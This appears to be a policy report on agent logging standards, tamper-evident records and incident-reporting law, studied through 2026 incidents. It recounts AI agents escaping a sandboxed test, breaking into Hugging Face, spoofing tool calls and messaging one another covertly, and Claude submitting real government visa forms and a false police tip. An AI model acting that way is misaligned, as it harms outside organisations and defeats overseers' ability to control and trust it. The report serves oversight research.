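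Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record that must name an accountable person. A regulator would then know whom to contact, but the record wouldn't show whether that person had approved the second charge to Maya's card.

### A format that is still changing

OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate location in June 2026 (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). As of 21 August, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026). Field names can therefore still change, and some already have. For example, the field for the model's provider was renamed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`.

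OpenTelemetry tells makers of older recording tools to keep producing the old version unless the user chooses the new one, so that customers' dashboards don't break. Both versions are therefore in use, and a regulator that searched only for the new name would miss agents that still use the old one. Recording software may also enter OpenAI in the new field when another company's model answered, because many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format.

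Many tools don't follow either version properly. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, ranked more than a dozen tools. Microsoft's, Amazon's and Pydantic's agent frameworks did well. Two other tools replaced the standard names with their own, and one sent every number as text. Another recorded tool calls as part of the larger step instead of giving each its own span, so Maya's two payments would not appear as separate steps. Groves calls the ranking personal and works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software. However, the faults are specific enough for others to check.

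Groves also warns that a wrong field name can produce a zero on a dashboard without any error message. A regulator that counted failed payments from such a dashboard might conclude that a company had none. Bank regulators largely avoided such errors in the Call Report by building their checks into banks' filing software. OpenTelemetry also has a checking tool, Weaver, but its use is optional.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

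The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness. Maya's travel agent would not normally count as high-risk. The invented lender's agent from the first section probably wouldn't either, if it only moved repayment dates and didn't assess whether customers could afford a loan.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to build in automatic logging. The logs must help to identify risks and major changes, support monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, watch how it runs (VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025)). Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer and requires it to monitor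 the system.

None of this sends data to a regulator. An authority can ask a provider for its logs if it gives a reason, but it first has to suspect a problem, and by then the logs may have been deleted. Tesla reported one fatal crash about seven months after it happened. After a delay that long, a company that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have them.

The Act specifies little about what logs must contain, and sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The last item is close to the missing authorization field, so lawmakers evidently can require such a field when they think the stakes are high enough.

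Two standards are supposed to cover the rest. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems. The draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), went to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. It covers logging during normal operation, during automatic checks and when a person intervenes. Logs would include error codes, failed operations, retries, and user identifiers where privacy rules allow (VDE). Under such a standard, the travel company would have to log the retry that charged Maya twice, if the law applied to it at all.

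The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and connects it to the Act. In May, Europe's standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC, released the draft for comment as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has separate sections on events that point to hazards, substantial changes to the system, monitoring after the sale, and monitoring by the deployer. Once the Commission formally recognises the finished standard, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the matching legal duties. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that in June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, but neither standard was finished.

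Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were late. The European Parliament and EU governments both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The draft international standard offers a sample log format that companies can adapt, not a fixed one they must use. This makes sense for a standard that covers both medical scanners and hiring software, but two companies could follow it and still produce logs that no program could compare. Regulators would need a narrower format for agents, and OpenTelemetry's is the obvious starting point because some agent frameworks already produce it.

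### Two terabytes a day

If agents completed 100 million runs a day, with 20 steps per run and a 1-kilobyte record per step, they would produce 2 billion records a day. Those records would total 2 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

Two billion agent records a day would cost about $1.2 million a year at the rough rate for the US stock market's Consolidated Audit Trail, $1.60 per million records. That system took in about 300 times as many records on an average trading day in 2024. The true cost for agents would probably be higher, because their tasks don't follow a few standard patterns the way stock orders do.

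The guess of 100 million runs could easily be too low. If 50 agents can produce 10,000 interactions an hour, about 8,300 companies each running 50 agents around the clock would produce 2 billion records a day. But even 100 times that many would be about a third of what the stock market's system handles.

Recording content would add much more data. If each step adds 2 kilobytes of text, storing that text once takes 40 kilobytes a run, or 4 terabytes a day. But OpenTelemetry's optional input field holds the whole conversation sent to the model in each call. If half of the 20 steps are model calls, the field stores the early messages up to ten times, and the total rises to about 20 terabytes a day. Web pages, images and long documents could make the total far larger.

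Companies often save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. A sample is enough to measure average speed but not to investigate rare harms. If the travel company keeps one trace in 100, it has probably discarded Maya's. Records without content are small, so a regulator could reasonably require operators to keep all of them and allow sampling only for the content.

### Records that are hard to fake

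An operator that controls its own logs can edit them, and sometimes an agent can too. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test and broke into another company's systems. Kainan and Hershman report that an independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is another reason to keep records where the agent can't access them.

Hash chains make later changes to records visible. A hash is a short fingerprint of a record, and changing even one character of the record changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record includes the fingerprint of the record before it. If the travel company deleted the record of Maya's second payment, the fingerprint in the next record would no longer match the record before it.

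The company could recalculate all the later fingerprints, which would take a computer very little time. To prevent this, it has to give the latest fingerprint to somebody else before it has a reason to cheat. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes, so sending one to the regulator every hour would take 768 bytes a day. The regulator could then ask for the records months later and check that nobody had changed them, without holding a copy.

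A related method, the Merkle tree, lets an operator prove that one record is genuine without revealing the others. The method combines the records' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. For 2 billion records, the proof needs about 31 fingerprints, or 1 kilobyte. The travel company could use this to hand over Maya's payment records but no other customer's.

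Neither method can reveal an event that the company never recorded. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* tested one way to look for such gaps. Two Apple engineers built a small online shop with five agents, which signed every record, then simulated attacks on the records. Their system detected 98.7% of forged records and 99.1% of old records that were sent again.

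Missing records were harder to find. The engineers first looked for unusually low numbers of records, which caught only 71% of the omissions because honest agents also produce few records at times. They then trained a statistical model on the usual order of each agent's steps, and it caught 92.3%. The misses came mainly from unfamiliar retries and fallbacks, such as the one that charged Maya twice. The attackers in this test were rogue agents, network intruders and people tampering with stored logs. An operator who runs the whole system could switch off the recording or train the model on incomplete data, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model would catch a dishonest company.

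Gaps can also have innocent causes. As OpenTelemetry (2026) points out, a dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting. A simple safeguard is for agents to send a regular "still running" message and number their records, so that a missing message or number reveals the gap.

A company can sign a record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record came from that company and that nobody has altered it. If the model's developer signed each tool call, the travel company couldn't invent a request to charge the card and blame the model. But as Kainan and Hershman stress, a valid signature does not show that the record is complete or true. It also can't stop anyone from deleting the record.

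In attestation by protected hardware, the processor takes a fingerprint of a program when it starts and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. A regulator can compare that fingerprint with that of the approved recording software. A match is good evidence that the machine was running the approved software, but the operator could still run a second agent on an ordinary machine without reporting it.

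The other party's records can expose both false and missing entries. The payment company has its own record of two €240 charges, whatever the travel company's trace contains. As with derivatives reports, the records are hard to match. Matching would be easy if the agent sent its call number, 03 or 04, with each payment and the payment company stored it. Otherwise, software would have to match charges by time and amount, which becomes unreliable when thousands of customers buy similar tickets. Matching also doesn't help when an agent acts only inside its operator's systems, such as by deleting the company's own files.

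### How ready the tools are

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing deployed AI models, based mainly on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services offered customers in May 2026.

| Rating | Methods |
|---|---|
| In use now (15) | **Monitoring:** counting tokens, counting reasoning and stored text separately, tracking where requests go, identifying customers |
| | **Verification:** signing tool calls, reporting capability tests, logging retrieved sources, exposing the model's reasoning |
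| | **Enforcement:** access control, output filters, regional limits, rate limits, permissions for actions, isolating tools, off-switches |
| About 2–3 years away (2) | Attestation by protected hardware, classifying workloads by which parts of the model they activate |
| About 5–10 years away (2) | Mathematical proof that a stated model produced an output, a hardware certificate for each output |
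| Speculative (1) | Measuring the energy each request uses |

A method belongs in the first group if a major provider sells the basic technology, even if no regulator could rely on it yet. Signed tool calls, for example, are in this group. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's output so that their own systems can recognise them when a customer sends them back, but an outside investigator can't use these signatures to verify what the agent did. A second expert rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed on five, but thought that signed tool calls and exposed reasoning were each a step further from ready.

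Business decisions are the main obstacle to hardware attestation. Cloud companies already rent protected machines, and Nvidia sells chips that support them, but none of the four providers offered attestation through its model API. Ansari expects the providers could comply with a requirement within two or three years.

The ratings also assume that the operator cooperates. Ansari tested each method against four kinds of adversary (the developer, the deployer, the user and someone who retrains the model) at three levels of skill. Of the 240 combinations, 154 were relevant, and the methods were adequate in only 38 of those, about a quarter. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Most of the methods also help the companies that run them with billing or stopping abusive customers, which helps explain why they work best when the company cooperates.

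This limit matters less for ordinary regulation than it may seem. Banks and power stations could also cheat, but most have staff, customers and licences to lose. Logs that are hard to alter, along with some matching against outside records, would probably make cheating risky for them. Better logging standards would not solve the problem of a government secretly running its own agents.

### Three companies, three partial records

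At least three companies took part in Maya's booking, and each saw something different.

| Company | What it can see | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text sent to the model, the tool calls it requested | Who Maya is, whether a person approved the payment |
| Travel company | Maya's account, her instructions, every step of the run | The model's full reasoning, what happened inside the payment company |
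| Payment company | Both charges, the amounts, the card | Her €250 limit, whether an agent made the request |

To establish that something went wrong, an investigator needs the limit from the travel company and the charges from the payment company. The model developer's copy could show whether the second payment came from the model or from the travel company's software repeating the first. Regulating only the developer would therefore miss many important records and decisions. Kainan and Hershman note that the developer doesn't choose the tools, passwords or approval steps in a customer's system.

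The developer may also delete its copy before anyone notices a problem. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content, while Google's standard period is 90 days (Ansari). If Maya notices the double charge on a statement six weeks later, OpenAI's copy may no longer exist. A longer period for everyone would weaken users' privacy. A better rule might let companies delete content quickly but keep the bare trace for longer.

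A shared identifier would make it easier to match records held by different companies. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common set of rules for such connections. OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for this protocol that let the agent pass its trace identifier to the tool provider. The payment company could then store the identifier with each charge. But both companies have to install software that supports this, and if a company between them drops the identifier, it can no longer link their records.

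Some violations can be detected only by looking at the whole chain of agents. In an example from the Apple engineers, an ordering agent passes European customers' data to a shipping agent, which passes it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each handover looks acceptable on its own, but together they break a rule against moving the data out of Europe. In the test shop, a system that checked each agent separately prevented 78.8% of violations of various kinds, while one that followed the whole chain prevented 98.3%. The engineers designed the whole-chain system and planted the violations, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere.

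### Agents on private hardware

All of this is harder if Maya runs an agent on her own computer, using a model anyone can download. The model's developer receives nothing, and no travel company keeps a log. Maya could record the agent's steps herself, but she could also switch the recording off. Ansari treats such agents as a gap in the ratings and doesn't rate them separately. Retraining a downloaded model can also remove its built-in safeguards, although controls outside the model can survive.

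Those outside controls are the most promising place to look. An agent on a laptop still has to use an airline's website and a payment network to buy a plane ticket, and both keep records. A regulator could ask large payment companies, online shops and cloud providers to record when a request appears to come from an agent, just as banks already look for suspicious transfers without monitoring their customers at home. These companies would need a reliable way to recognise agents, but an agent that controls an ordinary web browser can look much like a person. An agent that stays on its owner's machine, for example to write malicious software, would leave no outside record until somebody used the result.

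## What frontier developers must report, tested on the incidents of 2026

An agent's logs stay inside the company that runs it unless a rule requires someone to report what the agent did. Several such rules now cover frontier developers, but most did not apply to the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Shorter deadlines would not have helped much either, because deadlines usually run from when the developer discovers an incident, and both companies took weeks or months to discover theirs.

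### The rules

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and lists four kinds:

- Someone steals or alters a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this causes injury or death.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes injury or death.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
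- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

A developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

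New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Hennis (2026) explains in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, adds deadlines of two to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also calls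 for much more information than California requires, including the chain of events, the model involved, the cause and the developer's response.

The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may not have to tell anyone unless personal data is leaked, investors or consumers are harmed, or an industry rule applies (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), which commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

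Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the White House's AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". It called this "not optional" but named no penalty, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

In mid-October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes their main definition. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company notices. A near miss is an event that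 created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

| | California | New York and Illinois | European Union | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Injury, death, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Essentially the same | Serious harm of four kinds | An agent breaks its operator's limits, or nearly does |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code | "Immediately" |
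| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | State authorities | AI Office | White House task force, NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Content | Four short items | Similar | Events, harm, cause and response | Reconstruction of the agent's actions, cause and lessons |
| Internal use | Counts if it meets the trigger | Same | Unclear for unreleased models | Counts |
| Legal force | Fines of up to $1 million | From 2027 | The Act binds, the code is voluntary | No stated penalty |
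| Machine-readable format | None | None | None | None |

The empty last row does little harm for now, because officials receive so few reports that they can simply read them. But if regulators wanted to compare hundreds of incidents across developers, they would have the CFTC's problem with swap reports, where every firm described the same thing in its own way.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents being tested were supposed to stay in an environment cut off from the open internet. They escaped, looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and broke into its systems.

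OpenAI's technical report gives a detailed timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers Hugging Face's side.

| Date | What happened | Who noticed, and how | Who heard about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team observed it at around this time | No outside notice |
| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
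| 4–5 July | An internal software service failed after heavy use by agents | Another alert led staff to find that somebody had taken administrator control | The service's maker, on 6 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own security team and agents | Law enforcement, and the public on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents used OpenAI's internal accounts in unusual ways | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Staff, who began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
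| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Staff following up the alert | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible | | The public |

OpenAI therefore had three warnings before the break-in. After the third, it repaired the service and restarted its security tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The people in charge of incident response did not yet know that agents were leaving messages for one another, or why that mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could, in hindsight, have prompted a faster response.

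Tom's Hardware reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself two days after detecting it, but did not know who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI finally made the connection to the Hugging Face break-in through an alert about a different attack. On 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in. While investigating, staff found stored credentials that Hugging Face recognised as stolen. Without this second attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection. Staff began shutting down the tests less than six hours after the alert, so the slow part was noticing the problem.

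OpenAI has published far more about this incident than any law required. However, it asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That week includes the break-in but none of the three earlier warnings, so the public account of those warnings comes mainly from OpenAI, which missed them.

### What the law required for Hugging Face

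GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The breach apparently injured nobody, and no report puts the damage near $1 billion. It comes closest to the fourth kind of incident, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls. But to qualify, the model must also deceive its developer and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

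Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A lower threshold alone would have changed little. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July. If SB 53 had covered every break-in by an agent, OpenAI's report to California would have been due on 4 August. New York and Illinois would have required it by 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

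An earlier trigger for reporting would have made more difference. If the law had covered agents that reach the internet without permission, the 15-day reporting period would have started when OpenAI's staff saw this happen in late May. California would have had a report by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. Officials might not have known what to do with it, but preparing it would probably have brought the problem to the attention of someone senior at OpenAI.

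OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required it. Fischer and Presta raise a similar doubt because the breach didn't clearly cause any of the four harms. They add that the European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

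Internal use adds to the uncertainty. An unreleased research model did most of the work in the breach, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it. OpenAI offers the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers, which strengthens the case for reporting. But it would be odd if the duty to report depended on whether a weaker, released model also took part.

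Even so, the report to the AI Office had a practical result. The office gained enforcement powers on 2 August and sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about their summer incidents because the office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews). Companies may still contest the office's authority over these cases, but European officials are at least asking questions, whereas California's reporting threshold left its officials with no report to follow up.

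### Claude on live websites

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data or got around limits on its browsing. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than its earlier security incidents.

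In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer. It did this 20 times, leaving each application incomplete.

In another incident, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing (Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

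| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submitted them | One in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| Anthropic noticed | Late September | Late September |
| Anthropic told the agency | 8 October | 7 October |
| What the agency had done | Processed none of them | Marked the tip as spam and never passed it on |
| Anthropic told the public | 9 October | 9 October |

The first visa application went unnoticed for at least three and a half months, and the police tip for about ten weeks. Anthropic then took a week or two to tell the agencies. Philadelphia's police complained about the overall delay, but they had the tip in their own records all along and had noticed nothing to show that an AI agent had sent it.

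Neither the state laws nor the EU's definition clearly covers either case, since neither case caused serious harm. The federal definition of a control incident fits the visa applications well, because Anthropic had set the model to work on a practice form and the model left it. The definition fits the police tip less well, because Anthropic had told Claude to invent tasks on random websites and carry them out, so it is harder to say which limit Claude broke. Yet the false murder tip could have done more harm than an incomplete visa form if an officer had acted on it. A definition based only on broken limits may therefore miss cases where the operator set too few limits.

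Anthropic most likely found these cases by searching its stored transcripts, the full records of what its agents read, wrote and did, as it had already done over the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff came across transcripts that the scan had missed and found a fourth case, from January.

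Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the first four. The search was impressive, but it came seven months after the January incident, and Anthropic had kept the evidence all that time without looking at it.

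In other cases, developers knew about an incident but were slow to report it. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI also knew for weeks that its agents had used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board before confirming this in September, according to Hennis. In these cases, a firm deadline for telling the affected organisation would have helped.

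### Alerts that could have come sooner

For the two main episodes, a few simple fields and alerts could have saved more time than any deadline.

| Alert | When it could have fired | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| An agent connects to the internet when its operator has not allowed it | 26 May, and again on 8 July | 46 days or 3 days before the break-in |
| A repeated alert about the same test goes to a senior person | 5 July | 6 days before the break-in |
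| Software compares clues from a victim with developers' logs | 16 July | 4 days before OpenAI made the connection |
| An agent submits a form on a site outside its permitted list | May | At least three and a half months before Anthropic noticed |
| An agent submits a form to the police or a government agency | 18 July | About ten weeks before Anthropic noticed |

The first alert needs each run's record to include one field for the network access the operator allowed and another for the addresses the agent reached. Software can compare the two without understanding what the agent was trying to do. Some of OpenAI's training runs were allowed to use the internet, so an alert based only on the addresses would have fired constantly.

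OpenAI already had a more sophisticated alarm, the automatic review system from its commercial products. After the breach, OpenAI ran this system on a set of the agents' runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had not used it in the test because it wanted to measure what the models could do without safeguards. Letting the system alert staff without blocking the agents would still have allowed that measurement. Anthropic has since deployed software that blocks the action and alerts a person when a model unexpectedly gets online (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

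An alert also has to reach somebody who will act. The June alert worked as designed, and staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym but decided the test could continue. A hacking test is bound to set off security alarms, so each one was easy to explain away. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. A standard field that linked each alert to earlier ones about the same test would have made the pattern easier to see.

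The third alert depends on two companies sharing records. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI's logs contained both. If Hugging Face had been able to send such clues to the major developers in a standard format, software could have matched them to OpenAI's logs within minutes. This would work best for accidents, since a developer with something to hide could ignore the match.

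For the visa forms, the missing field is a list of the sites where the agent may act. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary might have prevented some of the failures, according to PyTorchKR's summary of its report (2026). If the instructions were machine-readable, a monitor could use the same list to trigger the alert. The list wouldn't have caught the police tip, because Claude was allowed to visit random sites. Catching that would have required a separate rule for sensitive recipients.

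These alerts are easier to design with hindsight. Each would also fire on many harmless events that someone would have to sort through.

### How many incidents to report

That burden is the most practical argument for a high threshold. Anthropic's simple scan produced 9.2 million flags and turned up four serious incidents. Reviewing each flag for one minute would have taken a person about 77 working years. Claude did the review instead, but a regulator that received unsorted flags would need similar software and would have to trust it. A state emergency office, which also handles floods and fires, could easily miss a serious incident among the flags.

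Companies also worry about legal exposure. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A wide duty to report could lead lawyers to edit every account until it said very little. Reports can also expose weaknesses in other organisations' systems, which is partly why Anthropic did not name the ones involved in its October cases. This is a good reason to keep some details confidential, but not to withhold them from the regulator.

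The argument for a lower threshold is that if developers don't have to report an incident until it causes deaths or a billion dollars in damage, the first evidence will come too late to prevent that harm. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the bar in the state laws. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says SB 53 was meant to give policymakers evidence about AI risks before they write further rules. Yet in the year's most important case, the state was not entitled to an incident report.

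Reports of near misses would have been more informative. The Hugging Face breach followed at least six weeks of smaller events, each of which looked manageable on its own. Avride's engineers found the fault in their software by looking at crashes and near misses together, and Cruise had more than 200 reported conflicts with pedestrians for every collision. An outside body that saw such events from several developers could also tell whether a problem was confined to one company or shared by all of them.

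The volume argument is weak against a rule that covers only agents that enter someone else's system without permission. Anthropic found four such cases in 481 million transcripts. Even if every large developer had ten times as many, officials could read all the reports. The argument is stronger against a rule that also covers near misses. An agent that tries a blocked web address and gives up might count as one, and this may happen thousands of times a day. The federal definition is meant to exclude such trivial cases by requiring a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, but each company will have to judge what that means. California's experience with disengagement reports suggests that their judgements will differ widely.

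A lower threshold would also put developers that search for incidents at a greater disadvantage. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, published what it found and drew a rebuke from the White House. A developer that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report, and its 15-day or 72-hour reporting deadline never starts to run. Unless the rules also require developers to search, the most careful companies will appear to have the most dangerous agents, much as in NHTSA's crash reports.

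## What the cases share and where AI agents differ

The reporting rules for frontier developers are too new for anyone to judge their effect, so older regimes are the best guide to what makes reporting work.

| Regime | What it measures | Who controls the sensor | How often data arrive | Who verifies them | What follows a bad reading | Measured effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and company filings | Totals in accounts | The firm | Quarterly | Software, agency staff and auditors | Questions, and compulsory steps for banks short of capital | Cleaner bank filings, but no count of safer banks |
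| Trade and order records | Each trade or order | Brokers, banks and exchanges | About a day later | In the EU, software compares both sides' reports | Follow-up by regulators, few fines | Fewer faulty reports, effect on trading unknown |
| Drug safety reports | Suspected harms | Patients, doctors and drug makers | Within 15 days if serious and unexpected | FDA reviewers | Investigation, a new label or rarely withdrawal | Unknown |
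| US smokestacks | Tons of sulphur dioxide | The power station | Hourly readings, filed quarterly | Testing teams and the EPA | An automatic charge per ton | Emissions down 93% from 1995 to 2022, partly for other reasons |
| Platform moderation | Decisions to restrict content | The platform | The same day to a month late | Mostly outside researchers | No known penalty | None found |
| Automated-vehicle crashes | Crashes with the system on | The carmaker or fleet operator | Days to weeks later | NHTSA staff | Investigation, sometimes a recall | Software fixes, effect on crash rates unknown |

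Only the smokestack row has a large, measured fall in the harm itself. The effects in the other rows are cleaner data or steps that regulators took. We can't tell from the smokestack case which features mattered, because American power stations had all of them at once. The Gujarat factory experiments are more useful for this because they changed the rules for some factories and not for similar ones.

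### Four explanations of success

A regulator probably needs a well-defined unit to charge for a harm, but not to discover one. The EPA can add up sulphur dioxide emissions, cap them and charge for them because everyone agrees on what a ton is. Doctors' reports of suspected drug reactions reveal harms that trials miss, even though "suspected reaction" is a loose idea. A well-defined unit also doesn't guarantee that reports can be compared. A dollar is as well defined as a ton, but company accounts are still hard to compare because companies choose some of the labels.

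Independent checking fits more of the cases. The EPA tests monitors against a second method and EU repositories compare two reports of each trade, while nobody routinely compares platforms' records with the posts they removed. Even an imperfect second record can give an investigator somewhere to start. In *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021), Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann found statistically significant differences between local governments' air monitors and those at US embassies and consulates. These differences don't prove tampering, because monitors in different parts of a city will disagree anyway. The bank Call Report fits less well, since filings improved within a quarter even though the new software mostly checked whether a bank's figures agreed with one another.

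Penalizing missing data also seems to help. In Surat's market for particle pollution, the regulator replaced missing readings with estimates that grew harsher as more data went missing. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) found that factories in the market reported more of their data throughout than factories outside it. The factories outside largely caught up later, so the penalty may mainly have made reporting start sooner. Drug safety is again the exception. Doctors face no penalty for not reporting reactions, and most don't report them, but a few reports of a very unusual reaction can be enough.

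The best evidence supports tying consequences to the readings. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial run before Surat's emissions market opened, in which 97% of one group of factories sent live readings to the regulator and none of the comparison group did. Each week the regulator sent messages to the five worst polluters among those reporting. A factory that stayed among the worst five for four weeks could expect a visit, but only a sample that officials took by hand could justify a penalty.

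The trial detected no difference in emissions. The comparison of average emissions was too noisy to rule out a fall of about 40%. A more informative version, which gives less weight to extreme readings, puts the largest likely fall at about 14%. However, 40% of the comparison factories had also installed monitors, which might have changed their behaviour even though they sent no data.

The later market, which cut emissions by 20% to 30%, set its fines in advance. A factory without enough permits paid twice the maximum permit price for every missing kilogram. But the fines can't explain the whole reduction, because the market also let factories trade permits, counted total emissions instead of the concentration during a visit, and had a cap that the regulator lowered from 280 to 170 tons a month.

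Silicon Valley Bank is the case that fits least well. Its capital was measured in a clear unit, auditors checked its accounts, it could not simply skip a filing, and US law required action if its capital ratios fell too low. The bank still failed because those ratios left out the losses on its bonds, which shows that a reading also has to include whatever is causing the danger.

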